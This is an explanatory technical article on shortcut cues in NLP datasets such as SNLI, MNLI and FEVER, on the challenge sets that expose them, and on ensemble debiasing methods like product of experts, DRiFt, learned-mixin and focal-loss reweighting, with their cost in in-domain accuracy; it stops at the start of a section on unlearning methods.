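# Ensemble and unlearning methods for removing dataset bias in language processing, and what they cost in in-domain accuracy

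## What is dataset bias, and how do researchers measure the cost of removing it?

In natural language processing, dataset bias is a surface cue that predicts the right label in one dataset but not in the task generally. A model trained on such data can score well by using the cue, then fail on text where the cue points to the wrong answer. From 2019 on, researchers proposed training methods, called debiasing, to prevent this. Some methods train the model alongside a weak second model that is given only the cue; others try to erase the cue from the model's internal representation of the text. These methods usually raised accuracy where the cue misleads, but often lowered it on ordinary test data. This kind of bias is a statistical property of a dataset, not prejudice against a social group, although fairness research uses the same word and some of the same techniques.

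### How the cues got into the data

Much of the work concerns natural language inference (NLI). A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled "neutral". One premise in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". It entails that there are at least three people on a loading dock, contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and is neutral on whether she sells the sticks to help provide for her family.

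SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs, with premises from image captions. A later dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), has about 393,000 and covers more genres. For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. They took shortcuts, which led them to use certain words more often with certain labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, counted which words go with which label. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction, presumably because negating a sentence is the quickest way to contradict it. Neutral hypotheses often added a purpose or a cause, as in the bamboo example, and entailed ones replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". The annotation guidelines may have encouraged these shortcuts. Their sample premise about two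 dogs in a field was paired with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. However, the workers used many different shortcuts, so no single word appears in much of the data.

Another cue, word overlap, depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. An easy way to write an entailed sentence is to delete words from the premise, and in SNLI 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that support the rule "if all the words are shared, answer entailment" and 261 that contradict it. These pairs make up less than 1% of the training set, but the rule is right on about nine in ten of them. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a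 negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model can use negation as a second cue for those pairs and still rely on word overlap elsewhere.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, give a formal definition. They split an input $x$ into biased features $b(x)$ and the features $g(x)$ whose relation to the label $y$ is stable, and assume that the two are independent once the label is fixed. With $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the test distribution, dataset bias means that

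$$p(y \mid b(x)) \neq q(y \mid b(x)), \qquad \text{while} \qquad p(g(x) \mid y) = q(g(x) \mid y).$$

On this definition, the problem is that the word "not" goes with contradiction more or less often at test time than in training. The word itself may be just as common, and it still carries meaning. Deleting it from the input would be a poor remedy, since nobody can judge an inference without seeing the negations. The definition also implies that researchers need information beyond the training data to know which features will shift in this way.

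### The hypothesis-only test

For NLI, part of that knowledge came from training a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. If the hypotheses held no cues, the classifier could do no better than the majority baseline, which always picks the most frequent label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI correctly, against baselines of 34.3% and 35.4%. Poliak and colleagues ran the same test in 2018 on ten NLI datasets and beat the baseline on six, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019). *HypoNLI* (2020) lists several names that papers use for this phenomenon, including "annotation artifacts", "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics".

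A classifier of this kind, which can use only the biased cue or little else, is called a bias-only model. Debiasing methods use it during training alongside the main model, which researchers want to make robust and which runs alone at test time. He and colleagues built three bias-only models. The first is BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, fine-tuned on hypotheses alone. The second uses hand-crafted features: which words the two sentences share, which occur only in the hypothesis, whether there is a negation, and how the lengths differ. The third takes both sentences as input, but only as sums of word vectors, without word order. Their accuracies, in per cent, are listed below with those of an ordinary BERT given both sentences in full.

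| Model | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 34.2 | 35.4 |
| BERT, hypothesis only | 61.8 | 52.5 |
| Hand-crafted features | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Sums of word vectors | 81.2 | 66.1 |
| BERT, both sentences | 90.8 | 84.5 |

The hypothesis-only BERT scored lower on SNLI than the much simpler fastText, so a single bias-only score is at best a lower bound on the accuracy a model can reach from the cue alone. However, the word-vector model's 81.2% does not come entirely from bias. The words in two sentences give a good deal of information about what the sentences could mean, and He and colleagues warn that a bag-of-words classifier does not succeed only by fitting bias. A debiasing method that treats everything such a model gets right as suspect may discard useful information.

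Newer data has similar cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the test on hypotheses written by language models. A BERT classifier trained on human-written SNLI hypotheses reached 72% on a filtered SNLI test set and 88% on the set from GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4's hypotheses contain much the same patterns as the crowd workers'.

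### Why ordinary training picks up the cue

A classifier with $K$ labels computes a score $z_k$ for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for an example with correct label $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y.$$

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.1 it is about 2.30. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct label and $p_k$ for every other label. These derivatives are all close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the correct label, so such an example has almost no influence on training. Some methods replace the correct label with a soft target, a full distribution $t$ over the labels, which changes the loss to $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$.

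This loss does not depend on how the model arrived at $p_y$. When the word "not" is enough to predict contradiction, relying on it lowers the loss as well as reasoning about the two sentences would. A biased example is one that can be labeled correctly from the cue alone. In an anti-biased example, the cue points to the wrong label. For example, the premise "I love dogs" does not contradict "I don't love cats", despite the negation. When biased examples far outnumber anti-biased ones, a model can reach a low average loss while getting most of the anti-biased examples wrong.

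### The paired tests

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same cues, so it cannot show whether a model relies on them. Researchers therefore report two scores. In-domain accuracy is accuracy on test data from the training source. Out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on data where the link between cue and label has changed, usually a challenge set built so that relying on a particular cue gives wrong answers. Many papers call these "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" accuracy. The word "domain" can mislead, since the topic and style may be the same in both sets.

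The usual challenge set for MNLI is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. In each of its 30,000 pairs, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but in half of them the premise does not entail the hypothesis. For example, "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced". HANS covers three versions of the overlap rule, in which the hypothesis merely reuses the premise's words, copies a contiguous stretch of the premise, or copies a complete grammatical unit from it.

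The "hard" subsets of SNLI and MNLI target cues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues ran their fastText classifier on the original test sets and labeled the examples it got wrong "hard". The pair about dogs and cats would be in the hard subset if the classifier took "don't" as a sign of contradiction. The researchers point out that hard examples can still contain cues. Removing the contradictions that contain "no", for example, makes the word a sign of some other label.

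FEVER is a fact-verification dataset. A system reads a claim and a piece of evidence from Wikipedia and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, against a baseline of 33.3%. A claim's wording can hint at its label, since 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data are in refuted claims. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) found that RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, reached 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence. To build FEVER-Symmetric, Schuster and colleagues wrote a counterpart to each pair of claim and evidence. One original pair has the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" and evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there. Its counterpart has the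 claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" and invented evidence that he never went. Each piece of evidence supports its own claim and refutes the other, so every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, and a model that sees only the claim does no better than chance.

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has over 400,000 pairs of questions, and the task is to decide whether the questions in each pair are paraphrases. Few of its non-paraphrase pairs share most of their words. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) added such pairs by swapping words and having people judge the results. One example is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?".

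SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset in which the answer to each question is a span of a Wikipedia paragraph. Models tend to choose spans near words that appear in the question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence was about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that had correctly answered John Elway then changed its answer to Jeff Dean. SQuAD is scored by F1 rather than accuracy, so a predicted answer that partly overlaps the true one gets partial credit.

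Ordinary models, without any debiasing, did as follows (per cent).

| Training data | Challenge set | Model | In-domain | Challenge set score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | HANS, non-entailment pairs only | BERT | 84 | 16, 4 and 16 on the three rules | McCoy and colleagues |
| MNLI | MNLI-hard | DIIN, an older network | 77.0 | 64.1 | Gururangan and colleagues |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, generated pairs | BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | Schuster and colleagues |
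| QQP | PAWS, Quora pairs | BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Mean of 16 models | 75.4 (F1) | 36.4 (F1) | Jia and Liang |

The score a model would get by relying only on the bias differs from row to row. On HANS, a model that always answers "entailment" would get 50%. BERT was right on 95% or more of the pairs where entailment is correct, and its accuracy over the whole set comes to about 55%. About 31% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" would get about 31%, close to BERT's 33.5%. People do not fail in this way. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, with about the same accuracy on both labels, and three linguists averaged 97%.

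The models could have done better on the challenge sets if they had been trained on similar examples. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training set, BERT rose to 85.0% on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on QQP. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples, BERT solved HANS almost perfectly with no loss on MNLI. Debiasing methods do without such examples. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) assumes no access to examples from the challenge set, only some prior knowledge of the cue. The accuracy loss at issue is therefore the loss from making a model robust with the biased training data alone.

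### The trade-off as a measurement

Measuring that cost takes four numbers. Let $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{out}}$ be the in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy of the ordinary model, and $A'_{\text{in}}$ and $A'_{\text{out}}$ those of the same model after debiasing. Then

$$\text{gain} = A'_{\text{out}} - A_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{cost} = A_{\text{in}} - A'_{\text{in}}.$$

In an early example, Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to FEVER training examples whose labels go against the telltale phrases in the claim. BERT's accuracy rose 3.3 points on the symmetric pairs, from 58.3% to 61.6%, and fell 1.6 points on the ordinary ones, from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM, an older and weaker network, gained 3.4 points with the same reweighting, but its in-domain accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.0%. ESIM lost three times as much in-domain accuracy as BERT for almost the same gain, so the gain alone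 is a poor measure of a method's trade-off.

Both differences should come from the same paper, because baselines vary. Ordinary BERT scored roughly 55% on HANS in McCoy and colleagues' experiments, 62.4% in Clark and colleagues', and an average of 61.1% in *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), with a spread of 1.1 points between runs. A method could therefore appear to gain six points only because it was compared with a baseline from another paper. Small test sets also make results less certain. The Quora part of PAWS has only 677 test pairs, which gives accuracy a standard error of nearly two points, compared with about 0.4 for MNLI's 9,815 development examples. A one-point loss on MNLI can therefore be better established than a three-point gain on PAWS.

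## How does training alongside a bias-only model work?

Researchers first train a bias-only model. They then train the main model on the same biased data, using the bias-only model's output to adjust the loss so that an example has less influence when the cue already gives the right label. After training, they discard the bias-only model. The methods differ in how the bias-only model's output adjusts the loss.

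### Building the bias-only model

Clark and colleagues want a bias-only model that does well on the training data and badly on the challenge set. Because they have no challenge examples to learn from, they pick features that they know correlate with the label in training but won't at test time. Any kind of classifier can use those features. For cues in the hypothesis, a hypothesis-only classifier is the obvious choice. For FEVER, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used a small network that takes only the claim as input.

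Clark and colleagues' bias-only model of word overlap, built for HANS, is a linear classifier with five features. Three measure the overlap directly: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear there, and what share of them do. The other two measure how close the words of the two sentences are in meaning. To make the classifier separate entailment from everything else, Clark and colleagues force it to give neutral and contradiction the same probability. They also weight the data so that entailment and non-entailment count equally, which stops the classifier from learning that one is more common. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues add a check of whether the hypothesis is a complete unit in the premise's parse tree, which is one of the three rules that HANS tests.

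For SQuAD, where the cue is nearness to the question's words, Clark and colleagues score each sentence of the paragraph by its TF-IDF similarity to the question, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. Every word in a sentence gets the same score, so this model can identify a likely sentence but not the answer within it. A second version ignores pronouns and numbers, because the distracting sentences in Adversarial SQuAD never repeat the question's. This version fits the challenge set more closely, but designing it requires knowing how Jia and Liang wrote their distractors, and someone preparing a model for unknown test data would not have that knowledge.

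Some of the methods come from, or were tested on, visual question answering (VQA), in which a system answers a question about an image. VQA models often predict the answer from the question alone. In the VQA-CP dataset, the typical answers differ between the training and test sets. For example, the most common answer to questions beginning "What sport" is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. Clark and colleagues' bias-only model for VQA-CP takes as input only the question's type, which is one of 65, such as "What color is".

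The bias-only model and the main model train on the same examples, so overfitting by the bias-only model is a risk. A bias-only model that memorised its training data would give the right label a high probability even where the cue points to a wrong one. The main model would then learn little from these anti-biased examples, which it needs most. Clark and colleagues consider their bias-only models simple enough to avoid this.

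### The product of experts

For a given example, let $p$ be the main model's probabilities for the labels and $b$ the bias-only model's. (In He and colleagues' definition of dataset bias, $b(x)$ stood for the biased features themselves.) A product of experts (PoE) multiplies the two probabilities of each label and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}.$$

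Training minimises $-\log \hat{p}_y$, the cross-entropy of the combined prediction, but adjusts only the main model. Clark and colleagues call the method "bias product".

They justify the formula with Bayes' rule. Split the input $x$ into the cue $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$, and let $c$ be a label. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(c \mid x) &\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b}) && \text{(Bayes' rule)}\\
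&= p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid c) && \text{(independence given the label)}\\
&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)} && \text{(Bayes' rule again)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Researchers want the factor $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the probability of a label given everything except the cue. They usually cannot train a model of it directly, because they cannot construct an input that removes only the cue. However, they can fit $p(c \mid x)$ and $p(c \mid x^b)$ to the training data. If the bias-only model supplies $p(c \mid x^b)$ and the product of the two models fits $p(c \mid x)$, then the main model supplies the remaining factor, $p(c \mid x^{-b})$.

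The derivation also divides by $p(c)$, the overall frequency of each label, but Clark and colleagues leave this step out. In MNLI the three labels are about equally common, so the division would change little. For reading comprehension, the bias-only model picks positions in a text and cannot easily learn that some are more common than others. For VQA, they want to remove the effect of label frequency anyway.

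The second line is the weak point because it requires, for example, that among contradictions the presence of "not" in the hypothesis carries no information about the rest of the pair. Clark and colleagues expect this assumption to be too strong in many cases, and their learned-mixin method, described below, relaxes it.

Hong and Yang derive the same form of loss differently in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*. They work with images, where the bias might be a link between hair colour and race, and assume that each training image has a label for the biased attribute. They define an ideal test distribution in which every class is equally likely for every value of that attribute. They show that a model can fit this distribution using the biased training data if, before the softmax, the logarithm of each class's training frequency given the attribute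 is added to the model's score for that class. This is the PoE formula with known frequencies in place of a bias-only model's predictions.

### Residual fitting gives the same loss

He and colleagues developed their method, DRiFt ("Debias by Residual Fitting"), at the same time as Clark and colleagues. A residual is the part of a target that a first model leaves unexplained. He and colleagues train a biased classifier with label scores $f_s$, freeze it, and then train a second classifier with scores $f_d$ so that the sum $f_s + f_d$ predicts the label. The second classifier therefore only has to correct the first. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities:

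$$\mathrm{softmax}(f_s + f_d)_k \;\propto\; e^{f_s^k}\, e^{f_d^k} \;\propto\; b_k\, p_k.$$

This is PoE again. Written out for the right label $y$, the quantity that DRiFt maximises is

$$\log \hat{p}_y = \log p_y + \log b_y - \log \sum_k b_k\, p_k.$$

Ordinary training maximises $\log p_y$. The term $\log b_y$ does not depend on the main model, so it has no effect on training. What DRiFt adds is the last term, which is larger when the main model puts its probability on labels that the biased classifier considers unlikely. The gradient of this term with respect to the main model's parameters is

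$$-\sum_k \hat{p}_k\, \nabla \log p_k,$$

so it lowers the main model's log-probability of each label in proportion to $\hat{p}_k$. When both models favour the same label, most of the downward push falls on that label. He and colleagues reason that the main model is then probably picking up the bias, since it has access to the cue along with the rest of the input. They describe the effect as extra negative gradient updates on examples with a low loss under the biased classifier, and say that these updates "unlearn" the bias.

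### The gradient on one example

A short calculation shows how strong the effect is. The main model's log-probabilities are $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_k$ is its score for label $k$. The subtracted term is the same for every label, so it cancels in the softmax and

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(z + \log b).$$

Since $\log b$ is constant as far as the main model is concerned, the derivative of the loss has the same form as in ordinary training, with $\hat{p}$ in place of $p$:

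$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \hat{p}_k - t_k,$$

where the target $t_k$ is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "not". The bias-only model assigns entailment, neutral and contradiction the probabilities $b = (0.05, 0.05, 0.90)$, and the main model assigns them $p = (0.30, 0.30, 0.40)$. Multiplying the two probabilities for each class gives 0.015, 0.015 and 0.36, which sum to 0.39. Dividing by that sum gives $\hat{p} = (0.04, 0.04, 0.92)$.

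If contradiction is the right label, this is a biased example. In ordinary training, the gradient on the contradiction score has size $1 - 0.40 = 0.60$. With PoE it is $1 - 0.92 = 0.08$, so the example has about an eighth of its usual influence.

If entailment is right, the example is anti-biased, and PoE increases the gradient on the entailment score from 0.70 under ordinary training to 0.96. It also changes the downward push on the contradiction score from 0.40 to 0.92 and on the neutral score from 0.30 to 0.04, so almost all of the downward correction falls on the label that the cue wrongly suggests.

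In the biased example, the ordinary part of the gradient raises the score for contradiction with a strength of 0.60, and the added term lowers it with a strength of 0.52, leaving the 0.08 above. In what He and colleagues call "unlearning", the added term can cancel the ordinary gradient but never reverse it, because $\hat{p}_y$ cannot exceed one. The main model therefore learns little or nothing from a biased example, but training does not push it away from the right answer. He and colleagues note that the gradient is zero if the biased classifier is certain of the right label, and exactly that of ordinary training if it gives every label the same probability. Small gradients may also explain why their debiased models converged slowly, which led them to train BERT for eight epochs instead of four and the older networks for 80 instead of 30.

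The main model stops relying on the cue because of how the gradients balance over many examples. Suppose that, of the training pairs whose hypothesis contains "not", 90% are contradictions and 5% have each of the other labels. Suppose also that the main model can use only the cue. In ordinary training, the gradients cancel out when the main model's probabilities match these frequencies, so it learns to predict "contradiction" with 90% confidence. In PoE, they cancel out when the combined probabilities match the frequencies. The bias-only model already matches them, so the main model settles at one third for each label. If it favoured contradiction more than that, the combined prediction would be overconfident, and the large gradients on the anti-biased examples would push it back.

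Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, state this for the general case. With enough data and a flexible enough main model, the probabilities that minimise the loss satisfy

$$p_k \;\propto\; \frac{P(y = k \mid x)}{b_k},$$

where $P(y = k \mid x)$ is the true probability of the label in the training distribution. The main model ends up with what remains after division by the bias-only model's output.

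The bias-only model therefore needs to be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right. Suppose that only 70% of the pairs with "not" are contradictions, with 15% for each of the other labels, but the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 90%. The division then gives the main model probabilities of about 0.11 for contradiction and 0.44 for each of the other labels, so it treats "not" as evidence against contradiction. For the case of two equally common labels, Xiong and colleagues prove that debiasing gets worse as the calibration error grows beyond a certain threshold. They also tested two common bias-only models, one with hand-crafted features on MNLI and one that reads only the claim on FEVER, and found both poorly calibrated. To correct this, they add a stage between training the bias-only model and training the main model. In the simpler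 of their two versions, they divide the bias-only model's scores by a single fitted number, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above one makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme.

### Learned-mixin and its entropy penalty

PoE trusts the bias-only model equally on every example. Clark and colleagues noticed a problem with this. The main model can sometimes tell from the rest of the input that the cue will be unreliable, and it then distorts its own prediction to cancel the bias-only model's contribution. At test time there is no such contribution to cancel, so the distortion causes errors. Their learned-mixin method lets the main model set the weight of the bias-only model for each example instead:

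$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x) \log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,w \cdot h}\big).$$

Here $h$ is the last hidden layer of the main model, and $w$ is a vector learned together with the rest of the model. (This $g$ is unrelated to the stable features in He and colleagues' definition.) The softplus function, which turns $w \cdot h$ into a weight, is always positive, so the main model cannot reverse the bias. A weight of 1 gives PoE, and 0 gives ordinary training. In the biased example above, a weight of 2 would raise the combined probability of contradiction from 0.92 to 0.995 and shrink the gradient from 0.08 to 0.005.

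The weights that the method learned on VQA-CP look sensible. The typical answer to a question beginning "Is this a" is "no". The weight was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the answer was "no", and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", which cannot have that answer. Across the test data, the weight was strongly correlated with the bias-only model's expected accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.77). Clark and colleagues also built synthetic data in which a marker at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the cue at its beginning is informative or random. The weight averaged 1.91 for informative cues and 0.00 for random ones.

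But the main model can also reach a low loss by learning the cue itself and setting $g(x)$ to zero everywhere. The combined prediction is then just the main model's prediction, so the method becomes ordinary training. This happened on SQuAD with the TF-IDF model that ignores pronouns and numbers, where $g(x)$ averaged 0.13 on one version of the adversarial test set.

To prevent the collapse, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, and call the result learned-mixin +H:

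$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big), \qquad H(u) = -\sum_k u_k \log u_k.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At a weight of zero, the bias-only part of the product is uniform, and its entropy over three labels is at its maximum of 1.10. For $b = (0.05, 0.05, 0.90)$, the entropy falls to 0.39 at a weight of 1 and to 0.04 at a weight of 2. The penalty therefore pushes the weight up, while the cross-entropy loss holds it down on examples where the bias-only model is wrong. On SQuAD, the average weight rose from 0.13 to 5.16. Clark and colleagues attribute this high value to the weakness of the bias-only model there. It gives every word in a sentence the same score, so the main model can often multiply the bias-only model's contribution by a large number. They saw a similar rise, from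 0.25 to 5.01, on a version of the TriviaQA question-answering dataset with all questions about locations removed from the training set.

The penalty's strength has to suit the dataset, and Clark and colleagues chose values ranging from 0.005 on some of the synthetic data through 0.03 for HANS to 2.0 for Adversarial SQuAD. None of their datasets had separate development data with a similar shift, so they picked these values using scores on the challenge sets themselves, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. This makes the method harder to judge, especially against PoE, which has no such setting to tune. Learned-mixin also loses the theoretical guarantee. Xiong and colleagues note that their formula for the best main model does not apply to it, because the weight changes during training.

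### Weighting the examples

A simpler approach leaves the main model's prediction alone and multiplies its ordinary loss by a weight. Clark and colleagues use this as a baseline, with a weight of $1 - b_y$, or one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the right label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalise it. Their debiased focal loss (DFL) is

$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y.$$

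Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues adapted debiased focal loss (DFL) from the focal loss, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017 to focus a single classifier's training on hard examples. The focal loss sets each example's weight using the classifier's own confidence, while DFL uses the bias-only model's confidence. An exponent $\gamma$ of 0 gives ordinary training, and an exponent of 1 gives Clark and colleagues' reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use 2 by default.

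In the biased example, where contradiction is right and $b_y = 0.90$, reweighting gives a weight of 0.10 and DFL a weight of 0.01. In the anti-biased example, where entailment is right and $b_y = 0.05$, the weights are 0.95 and 0.90. The table below lists the resulting gradients on the score of the right label. The last column is for the larger group of examples, 90% of which are contradictions. It gives the probability of contradiction that the main model would learn to predict if it could use only the cue and the bias-only model were perfectly calibrated.

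| Training loss | Gradient, contradiction right | Gradient, entailment right | Main model's final probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| PoE | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Reweighting | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| DFL, exponent 2 | 0.006 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

PoE and reweighting have similar gradients but produce different results. Reweighting leaves the main model with a clear preference for contradiction, because even after their weight is reduced to a tenth, the contradictions together carry almost twice as much weight as the examples of either other label. DFL with an exponent of 2 overcorrects, so the main model treats the cue as evidence against contradiction. Only PoE leaves the main model neutral. Real models can use more than the cue, so these figures should not be taken as predictions, but they do suggest that the exponent in DFL controls how far the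 method corrects and that no single value is right for every dataset.

A weight of $1/b_y$ would also make the main model neutral. Xiong et al. show that this variant, called inverse reweighting, has the same optimum as PoE. In the example, however, it would count the anti-biased pair 18 times as much as the biased one. He et al. instead tried a baseline that trains only on the examples the biased classifier gets wrong. In the group above, that would remove all the contradictions, and the main model would learn that "not" rules out contradiction.

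Reweighting also uses less information than PoE, since it depends only on the probability that the bias-only model gives the right label. Clark and colleagues constructed a case where this matters by adding a token to each hypothesis. The token named one of the three labels and was correct only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled one label out. A bias-only model that sees the token gives the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every example. Nearly all the weights are then the same, and reweighting differs little from ordinary training. PoE can still use the very low probability that the bias-only model gives the excluded label. Clark and colleagues point out that reweighting needs at least a few examples free of the bias.

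Method names in this literature do not always describe the method accurately. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) weights each example by the inverse of the bias-only model's highest probability, whichever label that belongs to, instead of multiplying probabilities. The biased and the anti-biased example above would get the same weight, since the bias-only model is 90% confident in both.

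### RUBi's mask

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, designed their method for VQA. During training, they add a branch to the main model that sees only the question. A sigmoid function turns the branch's output $u$ into a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and the mask multiplies the main model's scores:

$$\hat{z}_k = z_k \cdot \sigma(u_k), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

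The loss is the cross-entropy of $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{z})$. In Cadene and colleagues' illustration, the question asks for the colour of a banana. Most bananas in the training images are yellow, so the mask is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for "green" and "white". If the banana in the image is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If it is green, the mask shifts probability towards the wrong answer, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. As in PoE, this gives examples that can be answered from the cue alone less weight in training than the exceptions.

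RUBi is mathematically less simple than PoE because its mask acts on scores, not probabilities. The mask's effect depends on a score's sign, since a mask value near zero lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. Adding the same constant to all of a model's scores leaves its ordinary probabilities unchanged but changes the masked ones. The worked example above specifies only probabilities, so it has no single answer under RUBi, and the argument from Bayes' rule does not apply to RUBi. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues later applied RUBi to language tasks as a baseline, replacing the question-only branch with a hypothesis-only or claim-only model.

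### Training in two stages or together

Clark and colleagues and He and colleagues train the bias-only model first, then keep it fixed while they train the main model. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses the same procedure. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead train both models at once, which they call end-to-end training. At each step, the bias-only model learns from its own cross-entropy loss, and the main model learns from the PoE or DFL loss.

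When the two models share layers, such as an encoder that turns sentences into vectors, the gradient from the bias-only loss would train those layers to make the cue easy to read, even though the main model should not rely on it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore block this gradient from the shared encoder, so the bias-only loss updates only the bias-only model's own layers. Cadene and colleagues do the same in RUBi, where the main model and the question-only branch share a question encoder. The loss on the masked prediction still updates that encoder, along with the network that produces the mask.

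Training both models at once saves a separate run, but the bias-only model starts out untrained. While its output is close to uniform, PoE is close to ordinary training, and debiasing begins only as the bias-only model improves. Because a changing bias-only model is hard to analyse, Xiong and colleagues limit their theory mainly to two-stage methods. In practice, joint and two-stage training may perform similarly. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that their PoE performed about as well on HANS as Clark and colleagues' two-stage version, and they present end-to-end training mainly as a convenience.

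They also extend both of their losses to several biases at once, for example cues in the hypothesis together with word overlap. One option would be to train a single bias-only model on all the biased features, but they want to avoid a model that learns relations between those features, so they keep a separate model for each bias. Joint PoE multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of all $M$ bias-only models:

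$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\log p + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log b^{(m)}\Big).$$

Joint DFL averages the bias-only models' predictions and computes the weight from the average. It differs from joint PoE when the bias-only models agree. Suppose two of them both predict $(0.05, 0.05, 0.90)$ for the biased example. Joint PoE counts the evidence twice, and the gradient drops from 0.08 to 0.005. In joint DFL, the average equals either prediction alone, so the weight stays at 0.01. Counting twice is correct if the two cues are independent given the label, but if both models use the same cue, joint PoE overstates how well that cue predicts the label, which has the same effect as an overconfident bias-only model. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) also uses several bias-only models, but merges their outputs into one distribution with a softmax before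 multiplying it with the main model's.

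## How do unlearning methods remove biased features from a model?

Unlearning methods train a model so that its internal representation of the text no longer encodes the biased feature. Ensemble methods change the loss without directly constraining the representation. In privacy research, "unlearning" usually means deleting the influence of particular training records, which none of the methods here attempt, and He et al. use "unlearn" for the extra negative gradients in DRiFt, an ensemble method.

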